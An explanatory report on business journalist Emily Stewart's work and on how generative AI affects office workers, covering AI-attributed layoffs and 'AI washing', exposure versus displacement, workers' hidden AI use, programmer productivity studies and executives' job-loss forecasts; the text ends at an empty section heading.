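# Emily Stewart's reporting on generative AI and office workers

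## Who is Emily Stewart, and what has she reported about AI and office work?

Emily Stewart is a business journalist who writes about how ordinary people fare in the American economy. She covered politics for the financial news site TheStreet, spent more than six years at Vox, and moved to Business Insider in January 2024. ChatGPT had then been public for a little over a year, and office workers were asking whether similar software would take their jobs. This report has no article or interview in which Stewart addresses that question, so it attributes no opinion on it to her. Her closest piece to the subject is a 2021 Vox article about automation, mostly in warehouses and gig work, written before ChatGPT existed.

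### Career

Before she became a business reporter, Stewart studied comparative literature at Columbia University and then lived in Argentina for seven years, working mostly outside journalism, she told the journalism site Storybench in *Vox's Emily Stewart on the necessity of financial literacy*. In 2014 she returned to the United States with a financial technology startup, which laid her off after moving her back. The startup had been supplying articles to TheStreet, which offered her freelance work. When the presidential campaign began in 2015, she recalled, newsrooms assigned their senior reporters to Jeb Bush and newer ones, including her, to Donald Trump. She covered politics through markets and economics.

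Vox hired Stewart in 2017 as a general assignment reporter who worked weekends. Ahmed (2021) reported in *Vox taps Stewart as senior reporter for The Goods* that by June 2021, when she moved to that section of Vox, she had also hosted a short podcast, "Tell Me More". According to her biography at the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, she writes about how people experience "the forces of capitalism and money". She had become a senior correspondent by the time she left for Business Insider, a move Roush (2024) reported in *Business Insider hires Stewart to write about business, ecoomy*.

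Stewart's newsletter at Vox, The Big Squeeze, covered the legal and illegal ways companies get money out of people. She traced the idea to her flat in Brooklyn, where the only internet provider could charge whatever it liked. Her twist on the usual reporting about scams, she told Storybench, was to look at arrangements people accept as normal and ask why they accept them.

### How she picks and explains a story

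Stewart gave the Storybench interview while she was at Vox, probably in 2022, since she mentions high inflation, continuing job growth and a debate over whether the country was in recession. The working methods she describes in it may have changed since then.

Her stories tended to start with a remark in an interview that she recognised as the real subject, as had happened with a piece she was then attempting on New York's legal cannabis market. She also followed commentators such as Bloomberg's Joe Weisenthal to find developments in obscure parts of finance before the general press noticed them. Once she had a topic, she emailed people and hoped for replies. She said she had no wish to read academic papers and added, "I just want to call the author." This gets readers a plain explanation quickly, but the researcher is then summarising their own work and can easily leave out a weakness in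 the study's design.

Stewart said that economics reporters all call the same people, who tend to be white men. She made it a rule not to let a story run with only one type of interview in it, both out of fairness and for the practical reason that people in different positions see different things.

In the interview, Stewart said she had noticed that people click on stories in which they see themselves, as long as the story casts them as the victim and not as part of the problem. Vox's audience was fairly white and affluent, which advertisers liked, so a story about bosses ordering staff back to the office would always do well. She thought unpredictable shifts were a bigger problem, because they leave millions of workers unable to plan a week ahead, but she had not found a way to make her readers care about them. She was not talking about AI, but her remark suggests that, if she was right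 about readers, stories about AI and office jobs will attract more readers than stories about AI and, for example, warehouse jobs. The amount of coverage would then be a poor guide to where the harm is.

### The 2021 article on automation

Stewart's one piece on machines and jobs is *Robots Were Supposed to Take Our Jobs. Instead, They're Making Them Worse*, which Vox published in 2021 and the website Portside reposted in full. It mainly argues that employers were using technology less to replace workers than to watch them, rush them and pay them less. In this reported feature, Stewart interviews people, draws on other outlets' reporting, and argues for her conclusion in her own voice.

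Her choice of sources follows her rule. She quotes a lawyer from the National Employment Law Project, the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, a historian of technology, and two gig workers. Lyft is the only company that gives her a statement. This sourcing is thin for an article that draws a conclusion about what bosses want, since nobody who bought monitoring software or managed people with it explains why they did.

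Acemoglu explains how monitoring can reduce workers' pay. Suppose a delivery company wants its drivers to work faster. Decades ago it could not see what a driver did all day, so it might offer more money for more parcels. Now it can time every stop and penalise delays instead of paying bonuses for speed. The driver still has a job and delivers at least as many parcels, but the company keeps some of the money that used to go to the driver. A count of jobs lost to machines would miss this loss of pay. Acemoglu described a second harm: an employer set on close monitoring will be slow to invent new kinds of work, because new work is harder to monitor.

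The rest of the evidence is uneven. Stewart cites a report that injuries were more common in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. This fits her claim that automation raises the pressure on workers, but the difference could also be because Amazon put robots in its busiest warehouses. She also cites a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which half of large companies already monitored staff in unconventional ways, such as analysing their messages or collecting biometric data. Gartner expected 80 percent to do so by 2020. Stewart was writing after 2020 but gives no figure for how many did.

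Carlos Ramos, a former Lyft driver in San Diego, told Stewart he suspected the app of withholding rides from drivers who cancelled too many. Lyft, which held the data that could settle the question, denied it. Ramos had since become an organiser for gig workers, so he had a stake in the dispute. Accounts like his are good evidence of what it is like to work for an app whose rules nobody will explain, but a feature with two gig workers in it cannot establish whether the app withholds rides, or how often. The same limit would apply to a feature about office workers and AI.

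Stewart discusses desk jobs only briefly in the piece. She writes that sales of tracking software for remote workers rose at the start of the pandemic. She also cites the journalist Josh Dzieza's reporting in The Verge on an engineer in Bangladesh whose computer photographed him three times every ten minutes, and on a call center worker who had learned to say "sorry" a lot because software scored calls for empathy.

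Two parts of the article are out of date. The first is its use of Uber's self-driving cars as an example of a failed automation forecast. Uber's former chief executive had described self-driving cars as "basically existential" for the company, but Uber sold the unit in December 2020 after spending $1 billion. Waymo has since put driverless taxis into service in several American cities. The second part matters more for office workers. Autor told Stewart that automation in recent decades had hit jobs in the middle of the skill range, while sparing hands-on jobs that require dexterity and difficult, creative jobs. Generative AI broke that pattern because it produces writing, code and analysis. The article's account of which jobs are safe therefore doesn't carry over to office workers, though its argument about who controls technology at work may well do so.

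### Exposure and displacement

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Office workers, or white-collar workers, have professional, managerial, administrative or clerical jobs. Most disputes about how generative AI affects office workers depend on the difference between two words that newspaper headline writers often treat as interchangeable.

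*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of the chance to be hired for one, because AI does the work. Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that about 35 percent of white-collar tasks overlap with what AI could do. That figure measures exposure, so it does not mean that 35 percent of office workers will lose their jobs. Stanton also said it was too early to tell whether executives who predicted mass losses were right. The figure dates from July 2025, and the models have become much more capable since.

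The University of San Diego's guidance on AI and careers, for example, lists document review among the tasks that AI can take over from paralegals, leaving them more time for complex legal work. But paralegals also chase clients for missing papers, keep cases on the court's timetable, and answer to a lawyer when something goes wrong. How much of this other work AI could handle changes with each generation of models, so exposure figures go out of date quickly.

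Some invented numbers show how far apart the two measures can be. Take a law firm with ten paralegals who each spend 40 percent of their hours reviewing documents, and suppose software takes over all of it. Exposure is 40 percent, and the firm has freed the hours of four full-time people. What happens to the four depends on the firm:

- With the same number of cases, it can dismiss four paralegals.
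- It can dismiss nobody and leave posts empty as people quit. That is displacement too, though it never shows up as a layoff, and the person who loses out is a graduate who would have got the job.
- If cheaper review brings in two-thirds more cases, all ten paralegals are as busy as before.
- If someone has to check the software's output, and checking eats a quarter of the time saved, the firm has freed three people's hours and not four.

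The labor economist Ben Zweig, a guest on Afford Anything's *AI, Layoffs, and the Future of Your Career*, treats a job as a bundle of tasks. The podcast's summary gives two reasons why exposure to AI need not lead to displacement: firms adopt technology slowly, and workers adapt. Google's James Manyika has similarly said that a task is much easier to automate than a job, as Platformer reported in *An economist’s case against the AI jobs pocalypse*. Slow adoption is the weaker of the two reasons over the long run, because it delays displacement without preventing it.

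### Business Insider's own layoffs

In May 2025 Barbara Peng, the chief executive of Business Insider, which hired Stewart, told staff that the company would cut about 21 percent of them and was going "all in on AI". According to PR Daily's *Business Insider goes ‘all in on AI’*, it was the third round of layoffs in three years at the company, which belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer. In her memo, Peng cited AI products already in use, including a search tool for the site and an AI-powered paywall, and promised more within months. According to Marketing AI Institute's *Business Insider’s Layoffs Signal a Harsh Truth*, she also wrote that over 70 percent of employees regularly used Enterprise ChatGPT, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to companies, and that she wanted all of them to do so.

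The staff union called the announcement "tone deaf". It said members were suffering for the strategic failures of the company's leadership, and that no technology could replace real journalists. Peng's policy is not evidence of what Stewart thinks about AI. Her colleagues' Business Insider articles on white-collar job cuts, such as the one the reporter Allie Kelly discussed on The Chad & Cheese Podcast, are not evidence of her views either.

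Marketing AI Institute, which sells AI training to marketers, counted AI as a major factor in the layoffs, and the research firm EMARKETER, another Axel Springer company, included them on a list of layoffs linked to AI. But Peng also gave other reasons in the memo, writing that business models were under pressure, distribution was unstable, and the company was pulling back from subjects that had once done well on other platforms but no longer drew enough readers. The Penny Hoarder's *Afraid AI Might Take Your Job?* blames changes to Google's search algorithm more than AI's capabilities.

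The explanations overlap, because search engines now use AI too. When Google answers a question at the top of its results page, fewer people click through to the site that reported the answer, and that site earns less. A journalist who loses a job this way has lost it partly because of AI, but this is not displacement as defined above, because software has not taken over the reporting. The passages PR Daily quotes from Peng's memo do not distinguish jobs that AI tools had made unnecessary from jobs the company could no longer afford.

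## When companies say AI is behind job cuts, is it?

Sometimes it is. A few companies have named the work that software took over. But many executives, like Peng at Business Insider, mention AI alongside other reasons and give outsiders no way to separate them. This report has no article by Stewart on executives who cite AI for layoffs or hiring freezes.

### What an executive may mean

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer itself named AI as a reason. That can describe quite different situations:

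- AI already does the work. A company that needed 100 people to answer customers' emails now needs 60.
- The company expects AI to do the work soon, and cuts jobs before it does.
- The company wants to spend more on AI and takes the money from its payroll.
- The company hired too many people, has weak sales or is under pressure from investors, and AI makes a better explanation.

AI has so far displaced workers only in the first case. In the second, the company is betting on a forecast. The research firm Forrester expects many of these bets to fail because the companies have no tested software ready to fill the roles. It predicted employers would quietly reverse over half of AI-attributed layoffs, according to The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing*.

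Andy Challenger described the third case in April 2026. He is an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers pay to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Challenger's view that money for jobs is going to AI instead, whether or not AI can do those jobs. Meta cut jobs and froze some hiring while nearly doubling its AI spending, according to the BBC's *Tech CEOs suddenly love blaming AI for mass job cuts. Why?* (2026). If the spending forced the cuts, blaming AI for them is honest, even though no software does the work of the people who left.

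The fourth case is AI washing, which means giving AI as the reason for a cut made mainly for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Forrester uses the term more broadly, to include cuts that companies make too early in the hope of savings from AI. The broader meaning covers both an executive who sincerely overestimates AI and one who is hiding a bad year. Both may cut jobs that the company still needs, but only the second is misleading people about the reason.

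### Amazon, Block and Wix

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in a memo that AI would "reduce our total workforce", according to Communications of the ACM's *Will AI Take Your Job?*. Yet when Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, taking its total since October 2025 above 30,000, it said it was reducing bureaucracy and did not blame AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, treats this as support for the view that AI was not behind the cuts. Amazon's explanation may support that view, but it is also compatible with AI being a reason for the cuts, because Jassy had already said that he expected AI to shrink the company, and removing layers of managers is one way to prepare for that.

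Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, was much more direct. He announced about 4,000 layoffs, nearly half the workforce, to create "smaller and flatter" teams. In a letter to shareholders quoted by The Daily Upside, he wrote that Block was changing how it operated "at a time when our business is accelerating". If so, weak sales were not the reason for the layoffs, but over-hiring still could have been, since a growing company can have more staff than it needs. According to the BBC, Dorsey also said he wanted to get ahead of the change, so Block seems to have cut jobs in expectation of what AI will do. Readers can judge whether he was right by whether Block keeps its products running with about half the people and whether it starts hiring for the same jobs again.

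Wix, an Israeli website-building company, gave two reasons in May 2026 for cutting about 20 percent of its staff, or just over 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, cited both AI, with the need to become "a faster, leaner, and flatter organization", and the rise of the shekel against the dollar, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEOs blame AI for layoffs*. The exchange rate matters a lot to a company that earns dollars and pays salaries in shekels. To take invented figures, a monthly salary of 30,000 shekels costs about $8,100 when a dollar buys 3.7 shekels and $10,000 when it buys 3, an increase of 23 percent. That would be a reason to cut staff even if generative AI did not exist. Abrahami disclosed the exchange rate as a reason, so Wix is a poor example of AI washing, but nobody can work out from his announcement how many of the 1,000 would have kept their jobs at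 the old rate.

*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the labor data company Lightcast argue that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes. This test is also useful for reading layoff announcements. "Flatter" describes an organization chart and does not identify a task. When the software company OpenText laid off 1,600 people, it called AI its "number one priority", a phrase EMARKETER quoted from a BetaKit report, which does not identify a task either. OpenText planned to hire 800 people back in "strategic roles".

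### Why blame AI?

Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, thinks chief executives blame AI to avoid admitting to investors that they have handled the economy badly. Tariffs, falling immigration and unpredictable policy have made companies harder to run. She told Rogelberg that no chief executive is going to say, "Hi, I'm a really bad CEO." One who says the world is changing and the company must adapt can make the same cuts and sound farsighted. The consultancy Oxford Economics also suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause was something like past over-hiring.

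Paul Osterman, an emeritus professor at MIT who studies employment, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that executives have been promising smaller teams and more productive workers for 20 years. He added that in recessions, companies often dismiss people they already wanted to lose. He accepts that AI puts some real pressure on companies to reorganize, but thinks they mostly use it as an excuse.

The investor Marc Andreessen calls AI the "silver bullet excuse" for over-hiring during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) quotes his estimate that every large company is overstaffed by at least 25 percent. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which would prefer not to be blamed for layoffs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a similar interest, but he has said that while some companies are AI washing, some of the displacement is real, according to Fortune (2026).

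All of this explains why an executive might want to blame AI, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular executive did so falsely. People often cite share prices as well. According to The New Republic, Cisco's rose 13 percent after it announced 4,000 job cuts, and Coinbase's rose 4 percent before the market opened when it said it would lay off 14 percent of its staff. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors may simply like lower costs, whatever the explanation.

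Executives also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Bill Winters of the bank Standard Chartered told investors that AI was replacing "lower-value human capital", and later apologized on LinkedIn. Richard White, co-founder of the software company WiseTech Global, said it was easy to convince people they were stupid to pay $100 for labor when AI cost $2. The company's chief executive then received a handwritten threat of violence. After episodes like these, some companies that have replaced workers with software may prefer to blame the cuts on bureaucracy.

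Surveys show what executives think about AI when they are not announcing layoffs. In Forrester's 2025 survey, reported in *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*, 75 percent of business leaders agreed that AI was no replacement for employees, and 80 percent agreed that it would mostly augment what people can do. In a National Bureau of Economic Research study published in February 2026, nearly 90 percent of executives in four countries said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. Neither result shows that companies were wrong to blame AI for layoffs, because those companies could be among the remaining 10 percent or so, and most AI-attributed layoffs so far came after the surveys.

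### How many layoffs do employers attribute to AI?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. In its figures for the first 11 months of 2025, which Oxford Economics used, employers attributed 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5 percent of the total, compared with 245,000 to market and economic conditions.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Lichtenberg also reported that the Labor Department recorded 1.6 million layoffs across the whole economy in September 2026, or 1 percent of payrolls. At that average rate, employers attributed about one in every 320 layoffs to AI.

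The number of cuts attributed to AI rose sharply over the period that average covers. According to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, Challenger counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to November 2026. That is about two-thirds of all the cuts attributed to AI since the firm began tracking that reason in 2023. The last column below compares each monthly figure with the 1.6 million layoffs in September 2026.

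| Period | Who counted | AI-attributed cuts | Per month | Share of 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to October 2026 | Goldman Sachs | 208,000 | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
| January to November 2025 | Challenger | 55,000 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| January to November 2026 | Challenger | 142,393 | about 12,900 | 0.8% |
| May 2026 | Challenger | 38,579 | 38,579 | 2.4% |
| October 2026 | Challenger | 1,265 | 1,265 | 0.1% |
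| November 2026 | Challenger | 20,992 | 20,992 | 1.3% |

These percentages understate the effect on office workers because the 1.6 million includes people who lost jobs in construction, restaurants and other work that generative AI barely affects.

AI's share of announced job cuts is easy to misread because it also depends on the total number of cuts. The share rose from 4.5 percent in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21 percent in the same months of 2026. The number of cuts attributed to AI grew about 2.6 times, but employers also announced 41 percent fewer cuts overall, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Had the total stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12 percent.

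The monthly swings are also a reason to be cautious about the figures. Employers named AI for about 40 percent of announced cuts in May, 3 percent in October and 28 percent in November. A decline in AI's ability to do office work doesn't explain the drop between May and October. A few big announcements can move the figure, since Block's 4,000 layoffs alone would be three times the number of cuts attributed to AI in October.

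Challenger's count can overstate displacement. It relies on employers' stated reasons for job cuts, so AI washing inflates the total. It also counts announced cuts, which companies may take years to make or never make at all. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to use automation to cut its supply chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Many of those staff are unlikely to be office workers, and much of the automation may not be generative AI.

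The AI total can also be too low. If AI contributed to Amazon's cuts, they are missing from the total because Amazon gave another reason. The counts also don't include the contract writers whom the language-learning company Duolingo replaced, if the company just stopped giving them work. And they leave out jobs that disappear without a layoff, such as vacancies that companies never advertise.

### Work that AI did take over

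Some employers can answer the charge of AI washing by naming the work AI now does. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, cut 4,000 customer support roles. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* cites it and Duolingo as companies that said what AI was doing in place of workers. Customer support is a believable case because a company can count how many enquiries software resolves without a person, and it soon hears from customers if the answers are bad. Even so, 4,000 fewer roles need not mean 4,000 people out of work, because Salesforce has also reassigned staff while deploying AI, according to EMARKETER.

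In November 2026, job cuts attributed to AI spread beyond technology companies. Andy Challenger said that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI and connecting it to long-term plans for how they would do their work. The insurer Allstate plans to reduce its workforce as part of a program to use AI to become more efficient. Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic is therefore a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, although employers still blamed market and economic conditions for a third of November's cuts.

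Other companies have shrunk without layoffs. The Swedish payments company Klarna stopped hiring because of AI and let its workforce fall as people left. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, told employees they must show why AI could not do a job before hiring anyone for it.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that AI is causing mass layoffs, thinks a drop in junior hiring deserves more attention. In an interview carried by the radio station WVPE (2026), he said that junior staff used to do small, well-defined tasks while they learned the rest of the job, and that AI now does many of those tasks, so a company gains less by hiring a beginner. Each company can save money by leaving the training to others, but if they all do, they will eventually run short of experienced people. Kapoor said the evidence that companies were already hesitating to hire juniors was very early.

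Claims that AI caused a hiring freeze are even harder to check than claims that it caused layoffs. An executive with weak sales can blame AI for a freeze just as easily, and outsiders rarely know how many people the company would otherwise have hired.

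## How do office workers use AI, and what comes of it?

Many office workers use generative AI to draft emails, summarize meetings or write code, and many of them don't tell their employer. AI often makes them faster. But among programmers, whose work is unusually easy to measure, most of the extra speed has not led to more finished software.

This report has no article by Stewart on office workers' own use of AI. *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work* (Shibu, 2025) describes a Business Insider report, published on December 1, 2025, about people who secretly automate their work. One of them claimed to have cut his workweek in half. There is no evidence that Stewart wrote the Business Insider report.

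### How many workers use AI?

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, partly funded the research, which a University of Melbourne team ran independently. The team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Just over 32,000 of them were workers, in all kinds of jobs, including those outside offices.

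The survey found that 58 percent of employees intentionally use AI at work "on a regular basis", which includes people who use it once every few months. Only 31 percent used it weekly or more often. The 58 percent figure falls to 49 percent in advanced economies. Among employees who used AI, 73 percent named general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 70 percent used free public tools, compared with 42 percent who used employer-provided tools.

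Companies with a commercial interest in the subject have also published figures. Ivanti, which makes security software, found in May 2025 that 42 percent of office workers used generative AI at work, according to Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025). OpenAI reports in *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) that more than a quarter of US workers, and 45 percent of those with postgraduate degrees, use ChatGPT for work. Most of these numbers describe 2025 or earlier, so current use is probably higher.

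### How many hide it?

News stories often cite the KPMG and Melbourne survey for the claim that 57 percent of employees hide their use of AI, but the figure covers two behaviors, avoiding revealing the use of AI tools at work and presenting AI-generated content as one's own. It also includes people who said they did so "rarely". On each question, only about 40 percent said they did it sometimes or more often. Someone who avoids telling a client about using AI may still tell their boss.

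The 57 percent may also be a share of only the employees who use AI, because Gillespie and colleagues introduce this group of questions as being about them. If so, the figure comes to about 42 percent of all employees, since 27 percent never use AI at work.

Ivanti found a much lower rate, with one in three office workers who used generative AI saying they kept it secret, or 14 percent of all office workers. Gusto, which sells payroll software, surveyed 1,000 US employees and found that 45 percent had used AI at work without telling their manager, according to Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss*. Failing to mention AI use once is a much weaker admission than keeping it secret, and this difference in wording probably explains much of the gap. Ivanti also has a reason to want employers to worry about hidden AI use, though its figure is the lowest of the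 three.

Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, reported an MIT finding that workers at more than 90 percent of companies use personal chatbot accounts. That figure counts companies rather than workers, so a firm of 5,000 people could presumably be included even if only a few of them used such accounts.

### Why workers hide it and employers push it

Suppose an analyst writes five reports a week, one a day, and AI cuts the time for each to half a day. If she tells her manager, she may get ten reports to write, or the manager may decide the team needs half as many analysts. If she says nothing, she has two and a half days a week to herself.

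According to Axios, workers say they hide their AI use because they fear looking replaceable or being judged, the rules are unclear, their favorite tools are banned, or they want an edge over coworkers. *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses* (Braun, 2025) reports that some told researchers they liked having a "secret advantage". *Gen Z and Millennials Are Quietly Using AI at Work*, from NYSSCPA, describes a survey by Cox Business, which sells internet and phone services to companies. Nearly half of the Gen Z and millennial employees surveyed hesitated to share how much of their work involved AI, mainly because they thought it could put their jobs at risk.

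The worry about extra work is reasonable. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 workers. The researchers found that AI made staff more productive without reducing their workload, and warned that employers might come to expect the faster pace all the time, leading to burnout.

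Secrecy about AI use harms the employer. In the Melbourne survey, 66 percent of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 48 percent had put company information into a public tool. A manager who doesn't know that AI wrote a document has less reason to check it for the errors AI tends to make.

Behavior that breaks company rules, such as these uploads, was more common where the employer banned generative AI (67 percent) than where it had no policy (33 percent). Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may not work. I put less weight on the comparison than they do, because an employer may have banned the tools after discovering that staff were uploading confidential files.

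Many employers want their staff to use AI more. Angelo (2026) writes in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* that business leaders are rushing to adopt it to stay competitive, while many employees refuse to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well and that Coinbase fired engineers who would not adopt its coding tools. An employer that has paid for thousands of licenses also needs people to use them before it can tell whether the money was well spent.

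### Does faster work become more output?

Programmers leave unusually good records of their work in the form of *pull requests*, which researchers can count. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a colleague normally reads before it goes into the company's software.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. They had records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average rose from 21 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, so the company met its target in the tenth month.

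How much of that was due to AI is less certain. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed that month. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the old level by April 2026. But developers chose when to start. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero by the usual standard. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

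Workers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting one change into several small ones, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent, while AI reviewers filled the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but code that nobody understands can take years to cause problems.

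Evidence of the same shift elsewhere is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organizations, where changes with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

A pull request is still some way from a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through to the point of release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the gains shrank at each later stage:

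| What the researchers counted | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero means that one cannot replace the other at all. If a single stage of production gives code and human work equal weight, which is my simplification, output is (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−⅓), with both inputs starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Infinite code raises it by only 26 percent, unless people also do more or AI takes over some of their work.

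The study also covers four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared starting in 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and a count of releases doesn't show how much each one improved the product, so 30 percent could be too low as a measure of useful output.

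In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article on the study, Demirer recommends making teams smaller and moving resources to the later stages where work piles up. Programmers could be moved to different jobs or lose their jobs as a result.

### Do the results carry over to other office jobs?

The size of the gains in software probably doesn't carry over to other office work. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. A lawyer can't test whether a contract will hold up in court the way a programmer can test code by running it.

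The bottleneck seems more likely to carry over, because most office work also needs someone's approval. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI on advertisements for a think tank. Those working with AI made 50 percent more ads per worker, with better text but weaker images. In a real marketing department, a manager and perhaps a lawyer would then have to read the extra drafts.

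The time AI saves across whole jobs has looked small. A National Bureau of Economic Research survey found that AI saved workers 2.8 percent of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day (Fisher, 2025, *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*). The tools have improved a great deal since. The newsletter writer aleximas had earlier seen no effect of AI in national productivity statistics, but by March 2026 thought the newest figures were showing signs of one (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

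### What workers complain about

Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers anonymously, found that mentions of AI in reviews rose 240 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. Each review has separate fields for pros and cons. The share of AI mentions that appeared only under pros fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent in 2026, when 53 percent appeared only under cons, according to Allwork.Space's *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (2026).

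Among the negative comments, 20 percent described bosses using AI as a "job killer", 14 percent complained of pressure to use it, 13 percent called it a distraction from the main business, and 10 percent said management used it to "alienate" workers, for example through surveillance (Wilkins, 2026, *Employees Absolutely Loath AI in the Workplace, Survey Finds*). Insurance claims adjusters were the unhappiest, with 98 percent of their AI comments negative, followed by writers, editors and journalists at 81 percent and accountants at 80 percent. Directors and more senior managers were the most positive, and software engineers also leaned positive (Merchant, 2026, *Why office workers are turning against AI*).

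Despite Wilkins's headline, the 53 percent comes from workers' reviews rather than a representative survey, and people who write reviews may be angrier or happier than their colleagues. The figure also excludes reviews that never mention AI, so it doesn't mean that half of workers dislike it. Because comments are sorted by field, someone who lists "won't pay for decent AI tools" as a con seems to count as negative about AI. Many of the people who mentioned AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, probably worked at companies that built it, so part of the fall since then may come from a change in who is writing.

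The AIDE Institute, which tracks how companies adopt AI, also analyzed Glassdoor reviews and found the most negativity at companies where leaders' talk about AI had outpaced its implementation. Even there, only 27.5 percent of AI-related reviews were negative, according to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026). That is about half of Glassdoor's overall figure, though both come from reviews on the same site, so the result depends heavily on which companies an analyst includes and what counts as negative.

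## Have the predicted job losses happened?

Job losses have not happened on the scale that AI executives predicted. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and researchers who study the whole labor market find no sign of mass displacement. But employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs where AI can do much of the work, and none of the executives' deadlines has passed. This report includes no article by Stewart on fear of displacement or on the gap between forecasts and events.

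### What the executives predicted

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, made the best-known forecast in May 2025. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The five years end in May 2030. Some later articles exaggerate the forecast by leaving out "entry-level".

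Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'*). His deadline falls between February and August 2027. He was predicting the automation of tasks rather than job losses, though a firm would have little reason to keep paying accountants if software did all their tasks. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would replace half of US white-collar workers, but he set no date, so nobody can show that the prediction was wrong.

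In May 2025, Amodei had little labor market data to support his prediction. Anthropic's own research at the time showed people mainly using AI to help with their work rather than to do it for them. Axios listed recent job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike as citing AI. Two months later, the Harvard economist Christopher Stanton said it was too early to tell, which fitted the evidence better. But Amodei was predicting the effects of much better software, so employment figures from 2025 could not have refuted him.

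### How they changed their minds

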